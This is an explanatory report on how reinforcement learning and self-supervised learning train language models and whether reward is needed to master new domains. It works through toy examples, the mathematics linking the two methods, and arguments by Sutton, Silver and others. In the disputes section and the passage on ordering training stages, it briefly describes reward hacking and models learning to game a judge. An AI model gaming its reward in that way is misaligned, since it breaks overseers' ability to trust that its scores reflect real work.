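# Reinforcement Learning and Self-Supervised Learning: Is Reward Needed to Learn New Domains, and Is It Dangerous?

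## What are self-supervised learning and reinforcement learning, and what is in dispute?

Self-supervised learning and reinforcement learning (RL) are two ways of training an AI system. In self-supervised learning, the system learns to predict hidden or later parts of existing data from the rest, such as the next word of an article, a missing patch of a photograph, or the next second of a video. The data already contain the answers, so people don't have to label them. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives scores for them, and training makes higher-scoring behavior more likely. A person or a program has to supply the scores, but nobody has to know the right action in advance.

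Developers of language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, use both methods. They use most of their computing power for prediction and add RL afterward. Researchers disagree about how much RL contributes and how much risk it brings, and both disagreements depend on details of how the two methods work.

### Learning by prediction

The best-known self-supervised task is next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the beginning of a text, the model (a large neural network) assigns a probability to every token in its fixed vocabulary. Training compares those probabilities with the token that comes next in the text, then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable.

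The quantity that training reduces is the loss. For a text with T tokens to predict, it is:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(actual token | all the tokens before it)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over the text.

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." An untrained model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives each token a probability of about 1/32,000, so its loss at the word "jumps" is about 10.37. Suppose that after some training the model gives "runs" a probability of 0.30, "jumps" 0.20, and all other tokens together 0.50. The word in the text is "jumps," so the loss is −log 0.20, or about 1.61, however the other 0.80 is divided. Raising the probability of "jumps" to 0.25 reduces the loss to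 1.39 and lowers the combined probability of all other tokens, including "runs," by 0.05, because probabilities must sum to one.

*Large Language Models* (2025), an introduction for physicists, classifies next-token prediction as self-supervised because the text needs no explicit labeling, and estimates that typical training sets contain 100 billion to 100 trillion tokens. To reach low loss on that much text, a model has to learn more than grammar. Predicting the token after "The capital of Mongolia is" requires knowing some geography, and predicting the last line of a proof requires some understanding of the lines before it.

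### Learning from scores

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that acts in an environment, and defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

Suppose a counter starts on the second of six squares in a row, and on each turn the player chooses one of two actions, moving it one square left or one square right. The game ends when the counter reaches square 1, which earns 1 point, or square 6, which earns 10. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action on each square. The reward is the number of points the player receives after a move, which in this game is zero until the final move. The return is the total reward over one game.

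Suppose the policy at first chooses left or right by coin flip on every square. Four attempts in five will then end at square 1 and one in five at square 6, for an average return of 2.8 points. A policy of always moving right earns 10. An RL algorithm can turn the first policy into the second by making many attempts and raising the probability of the moves that occurred in high-scoring ones. It never receives the information that "right" was correct. An attempt that goes right, left, right, right, right, right scores 10, and the simplest algorithms give the wasted move left as much credit as the other five. The averages separate useful moves from useless ones only over many attempts. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

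An unlucky early run can also push the policy toward moving left nine times in ten. The policy will then reach square 6 only about once in 7,400 games, so the algorithm will have almost no evidence that the 10 points exist. The remedy is exploration, which means trying actions whose value is not yet known, even if doing so loses some points now. Next-token prediction has no equivalent problem, because the training text supplies the right answer at every position whatever the model predicts.

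Designers also have to decide how much a delayed reward counts. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the return as a plain sum of rewards for tasks that end, and as a discounted sum for tasks that go on forever, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor below one. The choice of factor can change which behavior is best. Suppose the first move is not discounted. With a factor of 0.9, the 10 points at the far end are worth 7.29, and moving right is still the better policy. With a factor of 0.4, they are worth 0.64, so it is better to take the single adjacent point.

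RL can be model-free or model-based. A model-free algorithm learns a policy directly from attempts, or learns to estimate the return to expect from each situation. A model-based algorithm uses a world model, often a learned one, which predicts what follows from a situation and an action. In the game, the world model would include the facts that "right" leads from square 2 to square 3 and that square 6 gives a reward of 10. The system can then plan by simulating games instead of playing them, which matters greatly when a real attempt takes a week in a laboratory. Learning a world model is a prediction task, so self-supervised learning can be part of an RL system.

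### How developers make a language model

The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documents the whole process in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models. The team pretrained the largest model to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data. The team reports that this stage takes most of the compute and gives the model most of its knowledge. The pretraining data include about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, which software pipelines produced for the purpose.

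Pretraining produces a base model. Many developers now train this model further in a stage they call mid-training, which *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes as a standard part of building frontier models. Mid-training for the largest K2 model added about 1.9 trillion tokens under the same prediction objective. This data was more carefully curated than the pretraining data and included records of AI agents carrying out tasks.

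A base model continues text, and people do not always follow a question with its answer when they write. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with this by training the model on chosen example answers. The loss is the same as in pretraining, though developers often count it only on the answer. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon fine-tuned an open base model on about 9 million examples containing 44.5 billion tokens, of which 27 billion counted toward the loss.

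RL comes in at this point. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) explain how the terms from the six-square game apply to language models. The situation is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the policy is the language model itself. The reward usually comes once, after the last token. A long conversation can involve more than 10,000 actions, compared with 250 to 3,000 in the famous game-playing systems of the 2010s.

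Two kinds of RL differ in where that reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a model of human ratings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard recipe:

- Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers.
- The fine-tuned model writes several responses to each prompt, people rank or compare them, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which response people prefer.
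- RL raises the reward model's score, usually with a KL penalty, a term that punishes the policy for moving away from the model it started from.

The other kind is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer. It might compare the answer to a math problem with the known solution, or run code against tests. The reward is typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. One widely used family of algorithms samples a group of answers to the same problem and, as *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) explains, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25. The correct answers get +0.75 and become more likely, and the wrong ones get −0.25 and become less likely. If all eight are wrong, every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Chang and colleagues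 therefore drop the problems their model always solves and, in most stages, those it never solves.

Much of the recent interest in RL comes from RLVR. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for OpenAI's current flagship, the company uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought before they answer.

Developers order these stages differently. The Amazon team put RLHF last because a model can learn to game a judge of open-ended writing more easily than a math checker, and a late stage leaves less time for that. The K2 team used RL to train five specialist models in fields such as search and scientific reasoning, merged them into one, and then ran a final round of SFT. *Represented but misread* (2026) notes that one version of OLMo 3, an open model, received RL directly on the base model, without SFT.

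Imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce a demonstrator's actions, counts as prediction here. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes SFT as training a model to mimic expert demonstrations, and the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) uses "imitation learning stages" for the training that comes before RL. Pretraining on human writing is also imitation in a looser sense, since a model that predicts what people write can also produce it. Imitation and self-supervised learning overlap only partly, since a system that learns to predict video of falling rocks, for example, is self-supervised but has no demonstrator to imitate.

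The demonstrator may also be another AI system. Some of the public datasets in the Amazon team's SFT stage contain reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with RL. A model can therefore learn through imitation alone behavior that reward produced in another model, so "trained without RL" is an ambiguous description of any recent system.

### What "new domain" and "necessary" can mean

A new domain is a field that the system has not mastered, but fields can be new in different ways. The following categories are provisional and not established in the literature.

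A domain may be documented, meaning that people have written down what they know about it but the model has not seen the material. The difficulty is then getting existing knowledge into the model. Anthropic gives May 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Claude Opus 5, so a programming language that appeared in June 2026 with a full manual would be a documented domain for that model.

A domain may instead be checkable, meaning that no one can demonstrate good performance, but a program or an easily run test can distinguish success from failure. For example, a newly invented board game has no masters to copy, but its rules determine who won. Similarly, if someone finds a formal proof of an unproved conjecture, software can verify it, even though there was no earlier proof to read.

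Finally, a domain may be uncharted, meaning that nobody understands it yet and no ready checker exists. The cause of a poorly understood disease is an example. Researchers have to work out what a good answer would look like as well as find it, and a single experiment may take years. Domains can also change category. A reliable simulator can make part of an uncharted field checkable, and a good textbook can make a checkable field documented.

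This report also uses a working distinction between three senses of "necessary". RL would be necessary in principle if no method without reward could master the domain, however much data and computing power it had. A single clear success without reward would refute that claim. RL would be necessary in practice if other methods could master the domain but would need impractically large resources. Testing this means comparing methods given equal resources. Finally, RL could be necessary to keep up with competitors, because a developer who did without it might build a capable system later than its rivals, or build a weaker one. This last claim depends on what the rivals do, so an agreement among them or a law could change it.

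In the six-square game, whether a system needs reward to find the 10 points depends on what it has read. It does not need reward if it has read the rules or the records of players who walked right, but otherwise it has to try the squares.

### The two disputes

One dispute is whether an AI system needs reward to learn new domains. Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on RL, and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, argue that a system must learn from the consequences of its own actions. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, expects systems to learn mostly through prediction. For existing language models, the question is narrower. Clay and colleagues describe it as whether RL can teach a model new behaviors or only makes the base model's existing correct behaviors more frequent.

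The other dispute is over whether reward is what makes AI systems dangerous. Those who think so point out that RL favors whatever scores well, including behavior that the reward's designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. They expect the consequences to get worse as systems become more capable. Others think the danger comes from high capability, however a system acquired it, or from how people use the system. Better rewards could fix the problem if it comes from bad reward design, but not if the danger is inherent in optimizing for reward.

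Whether RL is needed to learn new domains and whether it is dangerous are separate questions. Someone might think RL is necessary and its risks manageable, or that it is dangerous and unnecessary, in which case it would make sense to use less of it. Some researchers hold that reward is both necessary for learning new domains and the source of the danger. If they are right, a developer who leaves RL out to avoid the danger also gives up much of what would make the system useful in fields that nobody yet understands.

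## Where does the line between the two methods run?

A developer who wants to leave RL out has to know which training methods count as RL. RL and self-supervised learning have distinct definitions, but their mathematics overlaps a great deal. Next-token prediction is RL with an unusual reward, and RL with a KL penalty has the same target as updating a prediction on new evidence. A system can also learn a good policy just by predicting what high-scoring players do.

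### One update rule, two sources of examples

Both methods change a network's weights in small steps, each following the gradient of some quantity, which is the direction that increases it fastest. In prediction, that quantity is log p(example), the log-probability of an example from the dataset.

In RL, the quantity is the expected reward, which is the probability of each possible attempt times its reward, added up over all attempts. The weights affect the probabilities but not the rewards, so the gradient is the sum of reward × gradient of p(attempt). No computer could add this up over every possible answer to a prompt. A rule of calculus helps here: the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p. With that substitution, the sum becomes an average over attempts that the policy itself produces:

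gradient of expected reward = average of [reward × gradient of log p(attempt)]

This is the policy gradient, and the simplest algorithm that follows it, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares it with the gradient for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The RL gradient includes the reward as an extra factor, and its examples come from the policy instead of a file of expert answers. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) describes SFT as the special case in which every reward is +1 and the data are fixed.

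*Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does the conversion in the other direction. It treats each token as a complete attempt, in which the model guesses one token and receives a reward, and derives the reward that would reproduce ordinary next-token training. That reward is 1/p(token) when the guess matches the text and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example, "jumps" has a probability of 0.20, so the model would guess it one time in five and receive a reward of 5 each time, and the average update would equal the usual one. Wrong guesses receive no reward, but their probability still falls as that of "jumps" rises.

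So next-token prediction is RL in theory, but learning by guessing is much slower in practice. An untrained model with 32,000 equally likely tokens would need about 32,000 tries to guess "jumps" correctly once, and would then get a reward of 32,000. Ordinary training reads the word from the text and makes, in one step, the update that guessing would make on average.

The reward is also odd because it grows as the model's probability for the right token shrinks. Suppose "jumps" follows a certain phrase in 60% of texts and "runs" in 40%. Ordinary next-token training settles at 60% and 40%, matching the data. A plain reward of 1 for each correct guess would instead push the model to 100% "jumps," because guessing "runs" has a lower expected score.

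Developers can also choose something in between. Wu and colleagues pretrained models with altered versions of the reward. Some versions concentrated probability on the true token, and others preserved more variety. In their experiments, the more concentrated models did better after RL, although one might expect variety to help by giving the model more to explore.

### Reward as evidence

The KL penalty, which RLHF usually includes, prevents the policy from collapsing onto a favorite. Training then maximizes:

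average reward − β × KL divergence

The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's answers, of log(new probability / base probability). It is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify moving a given distance from the base model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the policy that maximizes this quantity:

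new probability = base probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities sum to one.

Suppose a base model gives three answers the probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Only the third is correct, so the rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and β is 0.2. For the third answer, exp(1/0.2) is about 148, so its weight becomes 0.01 × 148, or 1.48. For the other two, exp(0) is 1, so their weights stay at 0.90 and 0.09. Dividing all three weights by their sum, 2.47, gives probabilities of about 36%, 4% and 60%. The correct answer has risen from 1% to 60%, and the wrong answers keep their ratio of ten to one.

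The best policy still gives a wrong answer 40% of the time because always answering correctly would add more penalty than reward. A policy that is always correct would get a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.92, leaving 0.08. The best policy gets a reward of 0.60 and a penalty of 0.42, leaving 0.18. The base model has no penalty, but its reward is only 0.01. If β were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the best policy would give the correct answer more than 99% of the time.

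The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence. Here the base model is the prior and the reward serves as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof, covering agents that take many steps, that the target distribution in the formula is the best policy. Up to a constant, the training objective equals −β times the KL divergence between the policy and the target, so it is highest when the two are identical and the divergence is zero.

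One could even reach the target without training, by sampling answers from the base model, keeping every correct one, and keeping each wrong one with a probability of 1/148. About one sample in 60 would be kept, and 60% of those would be correct. Korbak and colleagues treat this kind of filtering and RL with a KL penalty as two ways of approximating the same distribution.

"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" argues that RL is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Without the KL penalty, maximizing reward eventually puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answers, even if exploration is perfect and the reward is exactly right. Generative Distributional Control, which moves a model toward a target distribution and is not equivalent to RL, gets comparable results. The paper concludes that RL with a KL penalty succeeds because it matches a target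 distribution, not because it maximizes reward.

This argument is strongest for RLHF with a substantial penalty. Some recent RL on language models, including the reinforcement pre-training experiment described below, uses no penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the policy has moved a certain distance.

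The formula also describes an ideal end point, which real training may not reach. An answer with a base probability of exactly zero stays at zero, since 148 times zero is zero. Language models give almost every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so rarity is the more common obstacle. In the example, an answer that starts at one in a million should rise to about one in 6,700. But an algorithm that samples a few thousand answers will probably never see it, and so never reward it. A later section covers experiments on whether RL can nonetheless give a model new skills.

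### Learning a policy by predicting from scores

RL can also use prediction as its training method. Upside-down RL and the Decision Transformer label records of past attempts with their returns, then train a network to predict the next action from the situation and that label. To use the network, one gives it a high return as the label and takes the actions it predicts. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues study this family of methods in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022).

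In the six-square game, suppose the records come from the policy that moves by coin flip. From square 3, this policy reaches square 6 in 60% of games after a move right and in 20% after a move left. So among the games that end with 10 points, three quarters of the moves from square 3 go right. All the moves from square 2 go right, because a move left ends the game with 1 point. A network that has learned these frequencies and receives the label "10" will therefore never step onto square 1. It wastes some moves but scores 10 in every game, while the policy it learned from averaged 2.8.

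Bayes' rule again explains why this works. The probability the network gives an action is the probability that the recorded players chose it, multiplied by how much that action raised the chance of the requested return. This product resembles the KL formula, with the recorded players in place of the base model.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the method finds a near-optimal policy under three conditions. The records must include the requested return often enough, the same action must nearly always have the same result, and the requested return must go down as rewards come in, so that it always equals the reward still to be earned. They also show what happens when these conditions fail.

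Chance is the most serious problem. Suppose one button always pays 0.9 and another pays 1 with a probability of 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Only the second button can pay 1, so a network given the label "1" always presses it and averages 0.1. The label "0.9" would solve this, but sometimes no label helps. Suppose a good button pays 1 with a probability of 0.9, a bad button pays 1 with a probability of 0.1, and the recorded players pressed the bad button nine times in ten. Each button then accounts for half of the recorded wins. The label "1" doesn't distinguish lucky wins from good choices, so the network presses each button half the time and averages 0.5, when always pressing the good button would average 0.9.

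The method also cannot, in general, combine parts of different records, even with infinite data. For example, one recorded trip might go from a house through a crossroads to a dead end, and another from a station through the same crossroads to a hospital. Many standard RL algorithms estimate the value of each situation separately, so they can find the route from the house to the hospital. A network that labels whole trips has no successful trip from the house to learn from.

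Even without randomness, the approach can need an extreme amount of data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a game in which the number of records needed grows roughly as 10 to the power of half the number of moves, so a 20-move game needs about ten billion. They consider the approach promising where actions have predictable results and the records are good, but unlikely to work as a general solution.

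### Rewards from unlabeled data

Several recent methods do RL with rewards that come from ordinary text. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) have a model write out its reasoning before it predicts the next token. The model makes eight attempts at each position, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the actual text and 0 otherwise. No person has to label anything, so by the usual definition the data are self-supervised, but the training algorithm is RL.

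Dong and colleagues did not test their method as a replacement for pretraining, although its name suggests one. They started with a 14-billion-parameter model that already had reasoning ability from DeepSeek-R1, and trained it on text from 4,428 competition math problems after using a smaller model to filter out the easy tokens. On the hardest positions in a test set, the trained model predicted 23.75% of tokens correctly. The starting model got 20.43% when it predicted directly and 1.41% when it reasoned first, so much of the training may have gone into learning how to use reasoning for this unusual task.

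Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, make the reward finer. They compare the probability of the actual next token after some reasoning with the probability from a slowly updated copy of the model that does not reason:

reward = log p(token, with reasoning) − log p(token, without reasoning)

If reasoning raises the probability of "jumps" from 0.20 to 0.40, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If reasoning lowers it to 0.10, the reward is −0.69. The model therefore gets useful feedback even when its best guess is wrong, and the method doesn't need a small model to pick suitable tokens.

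Hatamizadeh and colleagues also object that Dong's team began with a model that could already reason, which makes it hard to tell whether their method helps base models. They applied their own method to a 1.7-billion-parameter base model. Its average score on a set of math and science benchmarks rose from 30.32 to 36.03, while continued next-token training on the same text raised it only to 30.85. They report that their method kept an advantage even when ordinary training got 35 times as much data to match the compute used. After identical SFT and RLVR, the gap narrowed to 42.51 against 39.90. These models had already learned language and most of their knowledge through ordinary pretraining, so the results support adding this kind of RL at the end of pretraining but provide little evidence about starting with it.

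*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) applies the idea to longer pieces of text, rewarding a model for predicting the next segment correctly. In all these methods, the text contains the right continuation but not the reasoning that leads to it, so the model has to find useful reasoning by trial and error.

Agents that act in an environment can also do without outside scores. One approach is to train a policy to reach whatever goal it is given, using each attempt as an example of how to reach the place where it ended. Brandfonbrener and colleagues cite hindsight experience replay, which relabels failed attempts in this way. In the six-square game, a player who aims for square 6 and ends on square 1 has failed, but the same moves show how to reach square 1. *RvS* (2021) puts goal-reaching and return-conditioned policies in a single framework, since both predict actions from a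 desired outcome.

Curiosity is another approach. The system learns a world model and gets a reward for reaching situations that the model predicts badly. This sends the system toward places where it has something to learn, but it can also trap the system in front of noise, such as a screen of static, which stays unpredictable forever. Some versions therefore reward improvement in the predictions instead of prediction error. Self-supervised learning and RL are parts of the same loop here, because predictions determine the reward, the reward changes what the system does, and its actions produce the next data for the predictor.

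### What still separates them

The most important remaining difference is whether the model's behavior affects its training data. A pretraining dataset stays the same whatever the model does, while in ordinary RL the policy's behavior determines what it learns from next. In *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention*, Paul Christiano considers the data's independence from the learner's behavior the most important simplification in supervised learning. With such data, the learner does not need to explore, and developers can reuse the data as often as they like.

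Another difference is whether the training signal contains the right answer. Barto, who wrote the standard RL textbook with Sutton, calls reward evaluative feedback. It indicates how good an action was but, unlike the error in supervised learning, not how to change it. A student whose essay comes back marked "4 out of 10" has evaluative feedback, while one who gets back a corrected version can see what to change. The distinction can blur, since scoring every small step may provide almost as much guidance as a correction.

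Evaluative feedback can have an advantage when judging an answer is easier than producing one. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy et al. (2026) examined several explanations for what RL adds to fine-tuning and found the most support for one based on this gap. A relatively simple reward model is easy to learn from people's preferences. RL then needs to consider only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, a much smaller set than all possible policies, so the process needs less data overall.

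Failures are a less clear difference between the methods. Prediction has no failed examples and only makes its training text more probable. RL can give a failed attempt a negative weight, as in the group of eight answers where six wrong ones each got −0.25. These negative weights come from subtracting the group's average reward. With many attempts sampled from the current model, this subtraction doesn't change the average direction of the update, because raising the probability of the successes already lowers the probability of everything else. The negative weights mainly make the updates less noisy.

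When developers reuse old attempts, failures matter more, but they can also do damage. A probability cannot rise above one, but its logarithm can fall without limit, so an algorithm that keeps lowering the probability of the same failed attempt will eventually wreck the model. Sampling fresh attempts avoids this because the model stops producing attempts that have become improbable. An algorithm by Le Roux and colleagues keeps old failures in the data safely by reducing the weight of each one as the current policy becomes less likely to produce it. Dropping failures is also stable, but it keeps the policy closer to the one that generated the data, and on hard problems it may leave very few examples.

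### Is "RL" a useful label?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposes a loose definition with three parts:

- The system's outputs can be better or worse.
- Nobody has the ideal output to compare them with, even afterward.
- The system therefore has to explore, and to balance exploring against using what already works.

By this definition, both model-free and model-based RL count as RL. Training a base model does not, even though one can write it as a policy gradient, because the text provides the right token at every position.

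Others think the label is too broad to predict much. They see RL as a way of stating a problem, general enough to fit nearly any task. Christiano deliberately uses the term for most of modern machine learning, including supervised learning, and quotes Barto's remark that any supervised task can become an RL task. They find it more informative to ask how much freedom the training leaves. Suppose one team rewards a simulated robot only for crossing a field, and another rewards it at every instant for matching a recording of a person walking. Both teams use RL, but the second robot will almost certainly walk, while the first might roll, hop, or exploit an error in the physics simulator.

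Byrnes's definition captures part of this, since the recording comes close to being an ideal output. Three common methods are harder to classify.

*Agent Q* (2024) describes rejection fine-tuning (RFT) as sampling attempts, filtering them with a reward model or a verifier, and running ordinary SFT on what remains. Although this looks like imitation, it meets all three of Byrnes's conditions: some attempts are better than others, nobody supplied the ideal one, and the model had to find the good ones by sampling. If successes have a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 0, and the attempts are fresh, the RFT update is exactly the policy gradient.

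The two methods diverge as the model changes, because the attempts came from an older version of it. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that SFT on filtered attempts then maximizes a lower bound on the expected reward, and they tighten this bound by reweighting the examples. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the derivation. The new policy's success rate can be estimated from the old policy's attempts by weighting each success by u, its new probability divided by its old one. SFT in effect replaces u with 1 + log u, which is never larger. The two are equal at u = 1, but the replacement is 1.69 at u = 2 and only 3.30 at u = 10, so SFT increasingly undervalues large changes. RFT is therefore best classified as a conservative form of RL.

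Offline RL learns from a fixed set of scored attempts, often by other players or systems. The scores rank the attempts without identifying the ideal action, but the system never explores. So the third part of Byrnes's definition does not follow from the other two if someone else has done the exploring. Offline RL still differs from imitation, because it can combine the good parts of mediocre records into a policy better than any of them. However, it cannot learn what follows an action that nobody recorded. The question about freedom is more useful here than the label, because the records limit what the optimizer can find.

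Distillation trains a student model on a teacher's answers. *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning* (2025) expresses the effect of training on a teacher's correct answers in the same terms as RL, with the teacher's samples in place of the student's own. But the student is trained to match every token in those answers and has nothing to explore. Distillation is therefore imitation under both Byrnes's definition and a classification based on the student's training algorithm.

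The teacher may still have learned through RL. DeepSeek-R1 did, and it then generated the reasoning used to train the 14-billion-parameter model that Dong and colleagues started with. A rule against RL in a model's own training would allow that 14-billion-parameter model, but not if the rule also covered the source of the training data.

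## Why might a new domain require trial and error?

People who think RL is necessary for new domains usually argue that a system can learn what people know from demonstrations, but that there are no demonstrations of what nobody knows yet. There, no one can be sure in advance whether an untried action is good, so someone has to try it and see what happens. On this view, to go further than people have gone, a system must act, get feedback, and change what it does next.

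### Who makes the argument

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) claim that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used most of the human data that could improve a strong system, or soon will. They add that human data can't contain theorems nobody has proved. They suggest that a system trained on the human reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by testing hypotheses against the world, and Silver and Sutton expect that AI systems will have to do the same.

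Silver and Sutton argue that human ratings can also keep a system from discovering ideas that the raters don't already appreciate. An expert who scores a cake recipe on paper might reject an odd one that someone who ate the cake would report tastes good. Silver and Sutton call that report a grounded reward because it measures a consequence of the action. One of their examples of learning from such feedback is AlphaProof, a system for formal mathematics. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, and its RL algorithm then generated 100 million more by working with proof-checking software. It became the first program to achieve a medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

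Their definition of RL covers any learning by trial and error, including in-context learning, in which a model adapts to material in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. A language model that corrects its code after reading an error message is doing RL by this definition, although no reward has changed its weights.

"Reward is enough" (2021), by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, proposes more generally that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" (quoted in Sutton's slides, hosted by the Deep RL Course). In one of its examples, a squirrel trying to maximize its food needs perception to recognize nuts, memory to find the ones it buried, and some social skill to mislead squirrels that might steal them. A single simple reward might therefore produce many abilities that nobody rewarded separately.

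Sutton is also skeptical of language models as a starting point. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models have no goal in the world, so nothing makes one response right and another wrong. They can predict what a person would say, but he thinks they can't predict what will happen when they act. When Patel asked why imitation couldn't provide a useful base for later learning from experience, Sutton said that this was possible in principle, but that in practice approaches built on human knowledge have always lost to methods that learn from experience and computation.

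He also appealed to what he calls the big world hypothesis, that the world is too large for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. A new employee, for example, has to learn what their clients want and how their company works. If the hypothesis is right, even a system that had read everything would keep encountering small new domains that nobody has documented.

Sutton announced a startup called Oak Lab with his collaborator Khurram Javed in July 2026, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). They want to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode about the lab, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake" and argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator. In the design Sutton presented that month,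 an agent sets its own subproblems and learns a skill for solving each one. According to *Turing Award Winner Richard Sutton* (Hu, 2026), he acknowledged that nobody can build such an agent yet and that human-level AI might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

Silver has also founded Ineffable Intelligence, a company that Fortune (2026) describes as committed to reaching superintelligence through RL. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* reports that he regards language models as fundamentally limited because they build on human knowledge. The company's backers include Sovereign AI (2026), a British state fund, and Sequoia Capital, whose partners Huang and Lin summarize the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation." This plan is more radical than Silver's essay with Sutton, in which they hoped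 to combine self-discovery with the breadth that human data gave language models. It also goes further than AlphaProof, which began with human proofs.

### Evidence from games

Much of the evidence for this view comes from games. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It was given the rules and began by playing random moves. On each turn it searched through possible continuations of the game, and training then adjusted its network to predict both the move that the search favored and the eventual winner. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

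The two systems differed in more than their data, so DeepMind also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture on human games. This network was better than the self-taught one at predicting human professionals' moves but worse at playing Go. The self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 system for the video game StarCraft II, ranked above 84% of active human players after learning only to imitate human games. After RL against a league of varied opponents, it ranked above 99.8%. But the RL still used human data, which was not needed in Go. It started from the imitating agent and included a penalty for drifting away from it, partly because random play in such a complicated game almost never finds a sensible strategy.

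In both games, a program can check results perfectly and practice very quickly. AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games per second. Drug trials are far slower, and medical researchers may not agree on how to score a drug that lengthens patients' lives but makes them feel worse. Silver and Sutton concede that game-playing agents never progressed from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones. They expect future agents to do so by using measurements from the world, such as exam results, energy consumption and heart rate. This is still a forecast, and the game results are evidence only about domains where success can be checked, which may not hold in uncharted ones.

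Even in games, superhuman play does not always require learning from reward. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of possible move sequences and scoring positions with a formula that experts had largely designed by hand. It tried out moves in simulation but did not learn from reward.

### Should language models start with reward?

In *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) compare the usual recipe for language models, pretraining followed by RL, to AlphaGo. They call for models that learn to reason through reward from the beginning, as AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, learned its games. They published the final version at the machine learning conference ICML as *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*.

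Han and colleagues draw part of their evidence from two obscure programming languages. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a tape of memory cells and change their contents. A Befunge program is a grid of characters that the computer can read in any direction. Han and colleagues gave six models the full rules, worked examples, and tasks that are easy in Python. The models averaged about 12% in Brainfuck and 29% in Befunge.

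OpenAI's o1, which had extensive RL training for reasoning, did much better than the other models in Brainfuck. Given one example, it printed two-letter words correctly 71% of the time, while no other model exceeded 3%. It copied a string of five characters 95% of the time, against 9% for the next best model, but sorted five items only 1% of the time. But in Befunge, it printed words only about as well as the other strong models and, like nearly all of them, scored zero on the two harder tasks.

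Han and colleagues infer that next-token prediction teaches surface patterns instead of general procedures, and that later RL cannot easily undo this. But o1 also began with next-token pretraining, so its Brainfuck scores are some evidence for adding RL to pretraining but little evidence for replacing pretraining with RL.

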